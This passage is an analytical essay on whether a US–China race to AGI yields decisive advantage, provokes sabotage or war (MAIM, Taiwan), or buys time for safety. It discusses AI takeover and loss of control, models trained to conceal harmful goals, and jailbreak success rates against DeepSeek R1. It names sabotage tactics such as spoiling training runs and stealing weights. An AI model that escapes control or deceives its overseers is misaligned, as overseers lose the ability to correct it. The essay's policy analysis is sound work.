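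Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes a slower version, in which more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, which help build the next model, and the advantage compounds into a durable lead. Anthropic wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. However, the paper describes an ongoing contest for advantage, with no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Such a lead may be very valuable, but it isn't decisive in Bostrom's sense, because its holder must keep defending it.

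### AI that builds AI

In 2024 the idea that AI would speed up AI research was mostly a forecast, but by late 2026 there were measurements. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

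It is also unclear how much of the speedup came from AI. METR's estimate is 80 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power to test their ideas. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45,

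where labor includes the work of AI. In this model, doubling the pace through extra labor alone takes about 3.5 times as much labor, and a tenfold pace takes about 66 times as much. A million artificial researchers would be far less useful if they had to queue for chips.

This makes an intelligence explosion slower, but it also favors the country with more chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. In Tadepalli's model, that difference in computing power alone would make research about three times as fast, and the advantage would be larger if the artificial researchers ran on the same chips.

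A doubling in the pace of AI progress makes an intelligence explosion more plausible but does not amount to one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and he gave this as a reason to slow down. In December his co-founder Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that because alignment is so uncertain, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Yet the leader's quickest route to domination requires that kind of self-improvement.

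Even a leader that advances quickly might not widen its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the argument that diminishing returns to scaling make it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up, and followers can also distill the leader's models. The record so far fits this. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the American lead had shrunk from 12–14 months to 2–3 months by spring 2026, though other estimates from that year are longer. It also notes that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025.

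Followers can distill only models they can query. If a lab kept its best system for internal research, rivals could copy it only by stealing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security was generally thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. Until security improves, a rival with the skill and chips to use a leader's model weights can erase a large lead by stealing them.

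### What a six-month lead would buy

The size of a lead depends heavily on how quickly automation speeds up research, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose China reaches each stage exactly six months after the United States. The gap between them is then the progress American labs made in the previous six months. In the slow case, automation doubles the pace of research once; in the fast case, it doubles the pace every two months. The table gives the gap in months of progress at the pace before automation.

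| Time since automation began | Slow case | Fast case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 6 | 6 |
| Six months | 12 | 28 |
| One year | 12 | 224 |

In the slow case, the United States could spend half a year finding flaws in Chinese networks and fixing those in its own before China had a comparable model. It could also sell better products or use the time for safety testing. But it could hardly design, test and build a shield against China's nuclear missiles before Chinese engineers had equally good AI to work on countermeasures.

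In the fast case, the gap after a year is nearly 19 years of AI progress. That is close to the 20-to-30-year lead that Aschenbrenner credits for the victory over Iraq, though that lead was in weapons rather than AI. For the gap to grow this large, AI research would have to reach 64 times its old speed by the end of the year without running short of chips or ideas, and China would have to fail to steal anything important.

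Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in under a decade, which is somewhat more than ten years of progress per year. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would match the technological gap in the Gulf War, but a six-month lead would amount to only a little over five years of progress. That is useful in battle but far from enough to disarm a nuclear power. Situational Awareness suggests that "mere months" might be enough, but it relies on a different mechanism, in which the first superintelligences shut down opposing militaries by hacking, or small drone swarms threaten every enemy leader with instant death.

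### From a better model to a usable weapon

Hacking is the most plausible shortcut to dominance, because it doesn't require building factories. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. That month, Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs than they had fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

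In a reply in ChinAI, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and he reads the Firefox work as evidence that much of the software was already fairly well protected. The example supports both sides. A model that finds vulnerabilities will help whoever has it, and the country that has it first can patch its own systems while its rival's are still exposed. This advantage is real, and recent evidence supports it more than any other on the advocates' list. To be decisive, though, an attack would have to neutralize submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers at the same time, and the attacker would need to be sure in advance that it would work.

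For physical weapons, the disagreement is about how long adoption takes. Anthropic says a regime could field a new capability in autonomous targeting or drone swarms "in weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, including electricity, and found they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He adds that Anthropic's evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, and he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there.

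A reader of Ding's newsletter objected that he barely considers recursive self-improvement. The objection is fair, because a self-improving AI might work out its own applications, which electricity could not. Ding answers that organizations would still have to adjust. When OpenAI had a small team build software with no handwritten code, the engineers for a time spent every Friday cleaning up what he calls "AI slop". That was an early experiment, and better models will leave less to clean up. But people will still have to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers, unless robots can do that too.

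Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, presses the same point against Amodei. He accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But Amodei claims that a Chinese lead would let the CCP's projects "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones, and Bauschard asks what the lead would be in. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories. He asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether it can beat the other side's countermeasures, whether anyone can deploy it at scale, and whether it will outlast the next model release. If China could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that the United States could not detect, counter or recover from, that would be a serious advantage regardless of how each country's models ranked on benchmarks.

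Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it will obey the CCP. This is partly unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks and could dominate militarily if they avoided them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the objection more carefully. They argue that a decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI that provides it, which becomes harder the faster an intelligence explosion goes. So a fast explosion, which would make domination most likely if the AI's owner kept control, would also make the owner most likely to lose control and dominate nobody.

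### How AGI could shift power without domination

AGI could change which country is stronger without letting either one rule the world. The fullest recent account is CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Stokes doesn't try to predict whether AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and identifies five ways it could move power between the United States and China:

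- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information the world sees
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- the political effects of all this at home and abroad

Faster economic growth could matter a great deal, even without a wonder weapon. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible. If one economy grew by 30 percent a year and an equally large one by 5 percent, the first would be nearly three times the size of the second after five years and could outspend it on almost everything. But this advantage would take years to build up, and the rival would be trying to acquire the same technology the whole time.

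Stokes finds that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would have to apply it to particular tasks, which might sometimes prove unworkable or not be worth the cost compared with other methods. A country could also grow richer while job losses destabilized its politics. And AGI might arrive so gradually or secretly that neither government knew who had it, which would make it hard to exploit a lead of a few months.

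He recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. That makes sense only if the country in second place has time to recover. He also wants the government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which suggests he thinks second place could be bad enough to consider drastic measures.

The atomic bomb is the nearest precedent. An article for the Lowy Institute points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly. The monopoly lasted four years, during which the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. The United States was the richest country and alone had the most destructive weapon in history, yet it did not dominate the Soviet Union. This doesn't prove that a monopoly on superintelligence would go the same way, because the American stockpile was small and few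 Americans wanted another war.

### *Against racing to AGI*

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include these doubts in a broader argument that racing is bad even for the likely winner. They define a country as racing to AGI if it acts on frontier AI primarily to get there faster than others, so a country can develop advanced AI, even quickly, without racing. A racing country will avoid anything that slows its own labs and try to slow its rival's.

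One critique accepts many of the advocates' claims for the sake of argument, including that AGI may come soon and that losing to a country with a decisive advantage would be terrible. It then lists five possible catastrophes: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving alignment would directly address only the first. The others also require laws, treaties and institutions, and there isn't time to develop those during a race.

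Critics doubt that the first to AGI would dominate the rest, mainly because AI may improve continuously. In that case, AI at level 30 would dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates seem to picture some level of AI that defeats everything below it. If progress is continuous, the winner would need to be far ahead to dominate, and rivals could prevent that by theft or sabotage.

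They present the argument as a game in which two countries each choose whether to race. The numbers are one country's payoffs.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting deterrence and cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

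The advocates' view amounts to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. With the final payoffs, the game becomes a trust dilemma, in which both do best if neither races, but each will race if it expects the other to.

Doubts that the first country to AGI would dominate the rest change the table's result less than the paper suggests. With those doubts, racing is no longer strictly better than holding back, but it is still never worse, because its payoff is the same against a country that holds back and higher against one that races. If AGI doesn't bring domination, holding back alone should also be less bad, yet the paper leaves its payoff at 0. If that payoff were above 1, a country should hold back even if its rival races. The same follows if a mutual race is so likely to end in extinction that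 losing would be better, a possibility the paper mentions but sets aside.

They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. The order determines the kind of game, but in a trust dilemma the sizes determine how much trust is needed. With their final numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0, the order is unchanged but the threshold rises to about 85 percent. Someone who believes in decisive strategic advantage can therefore accept that the game is a trust dilemma and still race.

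They are most confident about cooperation among the alternatives. It would include enforceable safety rules or limits on capabilities, joint research, and ways to check compliance, though they concede that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. They are undecided about deterrence, in which states threaten to disable any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Deterrence might buy time, but it could escalate to nuclear war, and better algorithms would gradually reduce the need for large data centers, which are easy to target. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, since holding back makes the other side less likely to race.

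### The critics' dilemma

Critics argue that racing is unwise whether or not the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest, which remains uncertain. If AGI brings only a modest advantage, it can't justify a race that might end in catastrophe. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* warns that the United States could win such a race and end up in something like the Cold War, with better weapons on both sides and neither able to dictate terms. If AGI brings total dominance, a rival that understands this has a strong reason to stop the leader first. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman include this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*.

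Advocates can argue that an advantage might be large enough that losing would hurt badly, yet not so large that a rival would start a war over it. Amodei's "robust military superiority" could be such an advantage. It would justify substantial spending, better security at the labs and perhaps export controls, but it is much harder to see how it would justify a serious risk of losing control of the technology. Advocates can also argue that the advantage might be total but arrive too quickly for a rival to react. That requires something like the fast case, where the leader is also least likely to keep control.

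The dilemma also assumes that a country must reach AGI first to be safe. If domination requires a lead of many years, the United States can prevent it by staying reasonably close to China, without reaching AGI first. Amodei's position in September 2026 was similar. According to Bauschard, he wanted democracies to slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, but no more. If a lead of a few months is enough for domination, staying close won't protect anyone. But the American lead of 2026 wouldn't either, because one successful theft could erase it.

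## Whether a race would provoke sabotage or war

A country losing a race to AGI can try to go faster or try to stop the leader. The more complete the leader's victory would be, the more reason its rival has to try to stop it.

### Why a country might strike first

A security dilemma, in which countries become less safe by trying to protect themselves, can begin with a purely defensive step. Suppose the United States, worried about Chinese theft, moves its best AI researchers to a guarded site and stops publishing their work. Beijing sees a secret program guarded by soldiers and can't tell whether the resulting AI will protect American power grids or attack Chinese ones. China then starts its own secret program, which gives Washington a reason to add more guards.

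In his classic 1978 account of the security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, point out that the two are hard to tell apart in AI. Outsiders can count missiles, but much of the progress in AI lies in code, data and private computer clusters.

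A security dilemma usually leads to an arms race, which can go on for decades without a war. A state can normally put up with falling behind, because it may catch up later. But if it expects to be at a rival's mercy forever, fighting now at poor odds may look better than waiting. Scholars call this a preventive attack, as distinct from a pre-emptive attack on an enemy who is about to strike. Japan's leaders made roughly this choice in 1941. They knew that American industry far outproduced theirs and that an oil embargo would weaken them every month, so they attacked Pearl Harbor.

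A rough calculation shows when a preventive attack would make sense. Let *p* be the chance that the leader's project ends in domination, *s* the chance that an attack would stop it, *L* the harm of being dominated, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking beats waiting if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose China sees a 10 percent chance that the United States will use AGI to dominate it, and thinks missile strikes on American data centers would have a 60 percent chance of preventing this. The strikes then have a 6 percent chance of averting domination that would otherwise happen. If they also carry a 10 percent risk of a nuclear war that would be just as bad, China should hold back. If the chance of domination rises to 50 percent, the same strikes have a 30 percent chance of averting it, and China has reason to launch them. An American project that declared decisive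 advantage as its aim would raise China's estimate of that chance. Covert sabotage is much less risky than missile strikes, so it can make sense even when the chance of domination is low.

Past attacks on nuclear programs suggest how states might respond to a race for AGI. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of those countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This history gives good reason to expect sabotage, but less reason to expect open attacks between nuclear powers. However, no past program threatened a nuclear power with permanent subjection, which advocates of racing say AGI could do.

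### *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence and proposes a policy based on the threat of preventive attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. His co-authors were better known as hawks. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired a national commission whose 2021 report urged the United States to win the AI competition with China. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI war".

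*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China would not wait for the United States to finish such a project, because its survival would be at stake whether or not the Americans kept control of their AI. If they lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else, and if they kept it, China would be at their mercy. The paper imagines a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, that satellites could easily spot and missiles could hit.

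This looks more like Aschenbrenner's Project than the Commission's procurement program. But the objection applies wherever the computers are, because a government that announces a race to superintelligence tells its rivals what to fear.

The paper also sets out the possible results of a US project as a tree, which branches on whether China sabotages the project, which country pulls ahead, whether the leader keeps control of automated AI research, and whether that research produces a superweapon. Only one branch ends with the United States crushing China. The others end in escalation, American defeat or human extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues call extreme escalation the typical outcome but give no probabilities for the branches.

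Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, any state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. They could climb a ladder of responses:

1. Spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
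2. Sabotage the project covertly, by stealing model weights, spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Attack openly by computer, deleting code or disrupting the data centers' power.
4. Bomb the data centers or their power plants.
5. Widen the conflict by threatening things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default, since a leader can't easily protect itself. Burying a data center would make construction take three to five times as long and raise total spending to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get in. They want governments to make the standoff safer by telling each other what would trigger each step of escalation, building data centers far from cities and allowing inspections. They also want governments to agree not to fortify AI projects, much as the superpowers limited missile defenses in 1972 so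 that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

MAIM is meant to give countries time to build trust and work out methods of inspection. They might eventually develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision, but during the standoff they would keep competing in ordinary ways. The paper recommends export controls, American chip factories and more military drones. Schmidt and Wang oppose a bid for monopoly but still want the United States to compete hard, so they have given up less of their hawkishness than their attack on a Manhattan Project suggests.

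Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and compare themselves to analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. That denial is hard to reconcile with their advice that states expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja go further, saying that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs were building the next generation with full autonomy.

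### Whether sabotage would keep the peace

MAIM can work only if each country knows roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can know this. Spies can track chips and data centers, but better algorithms also matter and are much harder to detect. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Washington might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence quickly, and attack. If each side thinks the other may attack on a mistaken suspicion, each has a reason to attack first.

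Later evidence supports Arnold. Even METR, which had access inside Anthropic, was unsure how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and a foreign intelligence service would know far less.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan at least includes inspections. This is a fair defense of MAIM, and it also strengthens the case against racing. But it doesn't solve a problem identified in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to frontier AI development. The plan relies on the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a country needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

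Critics also say that the red lines, the points at which sabotage would begin, are too vague. Hendrycks's main example is fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this comes very late, leaving perhaps too little time to react, and that labs approach it gradually. If AI does 60 percent of a lab's research this month and 65 percent next month, it is unclear which month would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the final stage would probably last months or years and that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no one seems willing to test how devastating it would have to be. But the last step toward superintelligence might be harder to recognize than a power grid failure, because it could look like a lab's ordinary work.

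Even well-timed sabotage might only slow a project down. Developers watch their training runs closely and can restart from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and American AI runs on many kinds of hardware owned by several companies. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both projects continue more slowly. Mazarr argues in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's soil without using nuclear weapons.

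Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. It would raise the cost of racing, push the rival toward less risky methods and show that the attacker is serious. Their point about cost is plausible, since a lab that must defend itself against a hostile state has less to spend on research. However, they concede a good deal by allowing that sabotage might not stop a determined rival. A state that believes superintelligence will give it lasting control of the world is unlikely to give up because its opponent can delay it by six months.

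MAIM therefore faces a trade-off between threats that are believable and threats that would do serious damage. Covert attacks carry little enough risk that a rival would believe the threat, but they mostly cause delay. Bombing could do more damage, but a rival may not believe the threat because it might start a war between nuclear powers.

Mazarr points out a further weakness in the comparison with MAD. MAD was stable because both superpowers could retaliate after the worst possible first strike, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM depends on first strikes. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, also questions the analogy. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarize it, the critique is that MAIM lacks MAD's reliable retaliation and that victims might not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution,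 since it works by disabling a project, not by punishing anyone. Their answer is consistent, but it gives up the reliable retaliation that made nuclear deterrence stable.

These objections weaken the case for MAIM as a plan for peace more than they weaken its warning that a race would provoke sabotage. Several critics, including MIRI, agree that a country would be unlikely to do nothing while its rival built something that might rule or destroy it. If they are right, an American project would probably face sabotage, whether or not sabotage could stop it.

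### Nuclear weapons and the years before AGI

The RAND and Perry World House volume includes a more skeptical view of whether AGI would give anyone reason to start a war. Its contributors disagree on the question, and much of their disagreement is about nuclear weapons.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that AGI is very unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To do so, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys every enemy weapon or an almost perfect defense. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, with no chance of a realistic rehearsal, and the enemy could make it harder by adding decoys. A missile shield would prompt the enemy to deliver its bombs some other way. Russia, worried about American defenses, has developed a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon also suggests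 that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win, even if its army and economy are smaller. If this still holds after AGI, China would not be helpless against domination, and would lose most of its motive for a preventive attack.

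Fearon's argument about the nuclear age rests on eight decades of history. His claims about what AGI couldn't do are necessarily more speculative, though he ties them to the limits of physics, information and testing. He also takes no position on AI that escapes human control, so a Chinese leader who accepted everything he says about missiles could still want to stop an American project for fear that it would produce such an AI.

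Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same volume that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. A government that thinks its rival is about to manage a disarming first strike could attack even if such a strike is impossible. He therefore advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI, especially if its rival is nervous. Advocates of racing would find this advice hard to follow, since the promise of decisive military power is a large part of their case in Washington. Mueller admits that the government has little influence over how companies talk about AGI, and companies profit from the excitement.

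Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the most dangerous period is the "pre-AGI zone", when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell who is close to it. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. So she argues that moving through this period quickly might be safer than lingering in it. Once AGI arrived, it could also help leaders foresee how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a threat.

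Kreps's argument, which may seem to favor racing, assumes that rivals can see enough of each other's progress to adjust their expectations. If a sealed national project shortened the dangerous period, it would do so by making progress harder for rivals to see. Kreps also expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, much later than most advocates of a US-led project do.

In another chapter, Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, is more worried about speed. The Cold War superpowers had years to learn how to live with nuclear weapons, but AI could change the balance of power between countries in weeks. He describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated military systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. He also fears that a state acting on incomplete information might strike first because it believes a rival is close to neutralizing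 its nuclear weapons. Both scenarios are extrapolations, though the flash crash shows that automated systems can amplify each other's reactions.

### Taiwan

If China decided that time was running out, it might move against Taiwan before bombing anything in the United States. Factories there make most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an invasion or blockade of Taiwan might end the West's advantage in AI.

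Beijing could have two motives for acting against Taiwan. If it expected AI to give the United States lasting military superiority, it might conclude that its best chance of taking the island was now. It might also want to cut off American labs' supply of chips. China would have less to lose from such a cutoff because American export controls already deny it many of those chips.

Timing weakens the second motive. A blockade would stop new chips from leaving Taiwan, but chips already in American data centers would keep working. If the United States were a few months from superintelligence, a blockade would come too late to make much difference. It would do far more harm several years earlier, when Beijing would have less reason to panic. New chip factories in the United States would reduce the value of attacking Taiwan in the long run, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want them.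 But while the factories are being built, Beijing can estimate roughly when an attack would start to achieve less.

China's claim to Taiwan predates concerns about AGI, and so far it has not invaded. Hendrycks and colleagues show why the island's factories are vulnerable, but neither they nor the RAND and Perry World House contributors offer evidence that Beijing ties its plans for Taiwan to AGI. A war over the island for older reasons may be the more realistic danger. Mueller notes that either country might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. A war that didn't start over AI could therefore still lead to the attacks on data centers that MAIM describes.

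### The case for strength

Advocates of racing can answer that holding back is dangerous too. If the United States slowed down and China pulled far ahead, the motive to attack would shift from Beijing to Washington. Stokes of the Center for a New American Security already wants the US government to rehearse how it might stop a Chinese AGI project. Weakness can also tempt an aggressor. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left South Korea outside the line he said the United States would defend, and North Korea invaded that June. Historians disagree about how much his speech mattered, but few think that looking uncommitted made South Korea safer.

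Advocates can also point to the Cold War. The United States was richer than the Soviet Union and ahead in most technologies throughout, but the Soviet Union didn't attack it. Mueller, who is not an advocate of racing, notes that wars between states have been rare in the past 80 years. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should stop working in a dispute over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. He worries more about small covert attacks than about a major war, because they look cheap and are hard to trace.

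A wide lead might discourage a contest. A rival may think one act of sabotage will put it in front if it is a month behind, but decide it would do better to bargain if it is three years behind. Amodei's entente relies on holdouts reasoning this way. Mueller suggests that China might also accept coming second, letting the Americans build AGI first, then copying it and trying to put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the work China hoped to copy. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither government seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat.

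These are good arguments for strong armed forces and well-defended labs, but much weaker ones for seeking a decisive advantage. Once the Soviet Union had a large arsenal, the American lead in the Cold War never removed its ability to retaliate, so the peace of those years is little evidence of what would happen if a lead did remove a rival's ability to retaliate. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States, whose economy was several times larger, because it expected the gap to become unbearable. The claim that a wide lead would calm China is speculative, since nobody has such a lead. In 2026 the United States was months ahead, and while it worked to get years ahead, China could still hope to stop it.

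Whether China attacked would depend as much on what it expected from an American victory as on the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner would have the United States make China an offer only once an American victory was certain. By then China would already have had to decide whether to attack, and it would have no way to make the United States keep its word.

Two RAND proposals reflect much of the advocates' concern for strength but drop the bid for supremacy. Mazarr wants the United States to stay level with China in AI, promise not to attack its AI projects, and disperse and protect its own so that a surprise attack would fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first and say their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. Dispersing and protecting AI projects is close to the fortification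 that Hendrycks and colleagues consider provocative, since rivals could no longer stop a project by sabotaging it. Mazarr can accept this risk because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single project would threaten China with sudden defeat. If he is wrong, protecting the labs could provoke an attack.

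## Whether a lead buys time for safety

Many advocates of racing want a lead partly because they think AGI could escape human control. Aschenbrenner, for instance, would use part of a two-year lead for alignment research when AGI development became dangerous.

Anthropic similarly argued in *2028* that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China would go best while the United States is far ahead.

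The company doubts that Chinese labs would be as careful if they led. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When US government testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is good evidence that American companies do more to prevent misuse, but it doesn't show that they could control a superintelligence.

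A lead makes people safer only if whoever holds it slows down and the time gained is enough to make the technology safe.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark doubts that the time would be enough. In *The Hopium Wars*, his reply to Amodei's entente strategy, he argues roughly as follows:

1. If the United States and its allies scale up quickly, China will too.
2. Both will cut corners on safety in order to win.
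3. One of them will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.
4. That AGI will take over, whichever country built it.

Tegmark calls the race to AGI between the US and China a suicide race because both countries lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. His argument depends on AGI arriving before a method of controlling it, not on when it arrives.

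The claim that a US-led project would provoke China into racing looks weaker than it did in 2024, since two years of American racing have not drawn Beijing into a crash program. But the critics' conclusion can hold without that claim, because if nobody can control AGI, an American project would lose control of it even with no rival.

Most of the argument therefore depends on the third step. Tegmark describes two traditional approaches. Developers could learn to control something much smarter than themselves, for example through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended. Or they could give the system good goals and ensure that it keeps them as it makes itself far more intelligent. He thinks both are far off. In his view, most of what companies call alignment trains a model not to say harmful things, when it should train the model not to want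 them. He compares the current practice to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his opinions.

Tegmark also expected the first AGI to be a hybrid that combined language models with memory, databases and other tools, and he considered research on controlling hybrids extremely primitive. He challenged companies to publish a plan for controlling one. He would assume that a company claiming to hide such a plan from competitors was lying, because a company that lost the race would still want the winner to keep control of its AGI.

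His alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Companies could develop and sell any tool that met national safety standards, which would be stricter for more dangerous tools. American regulators require the failure rate of a jet engine to be below 0.0001 percent per hour, and the risk of a nuclear meltdown to be below 0.0001 percent per year. A company could not sell an AGI until it supplied a comparable figure, just as a drug company can't sell a drug without regulators' approval. For AI that might escape control, the rules would cover development as well as sale.

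Tegmark thinks this would encourage research on control, since a company that solved the problem could make great profits. He also thinks tools can provide almost everything people now hope to get from AI, and that AGI would be worth waiting a couple of decades for.

### Replies to Tegmark

Readers of the essay objected most to Tegmark's alternative, tool AI. One, who agreed with him about the entente, complained that he had defined tool AI as any AI that people can control, so his advice amounted to building AI safely. Another pointed out that a harmless assistant might write the code for a dangerous system if a user asked. Tegmark answered that developers would have to demonstrate control before release, and that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. This makes his plan coherent, but also much stricter than his slogan "full steam ahead with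 tool AI" suggests. The general-purpose agents that companies were selling by late 2026 would probably have failed his test.

One commenter answered Tegmark's challenge to produce a plan by proposing to train AI on large artificial datasets that illustrate human values, before it becomes capable enough to deceive the people evaluating it. He also argued that researchers have many approaches to try and need only one to work. Tegmark replied that the plan contained no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk, and that it would be crazy to demand less of AGI than of an airplane. The commenter thought several imperfect safeguards could together provide enough protection.

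Having many approaches to safety raises the chance that one will succeed. But developers also have to know which one has succeeded, and a lab with a few months' lead would have to find out quickly.

Commenters also discussed the fear that permanent dictatorship is a bigger danger than loss of control. One observed that a dictator can use AI to rule forever only if people keep control of the AI:

P(permanent dictatorship) = P(people keep control) × P(dictatorship, if they do).

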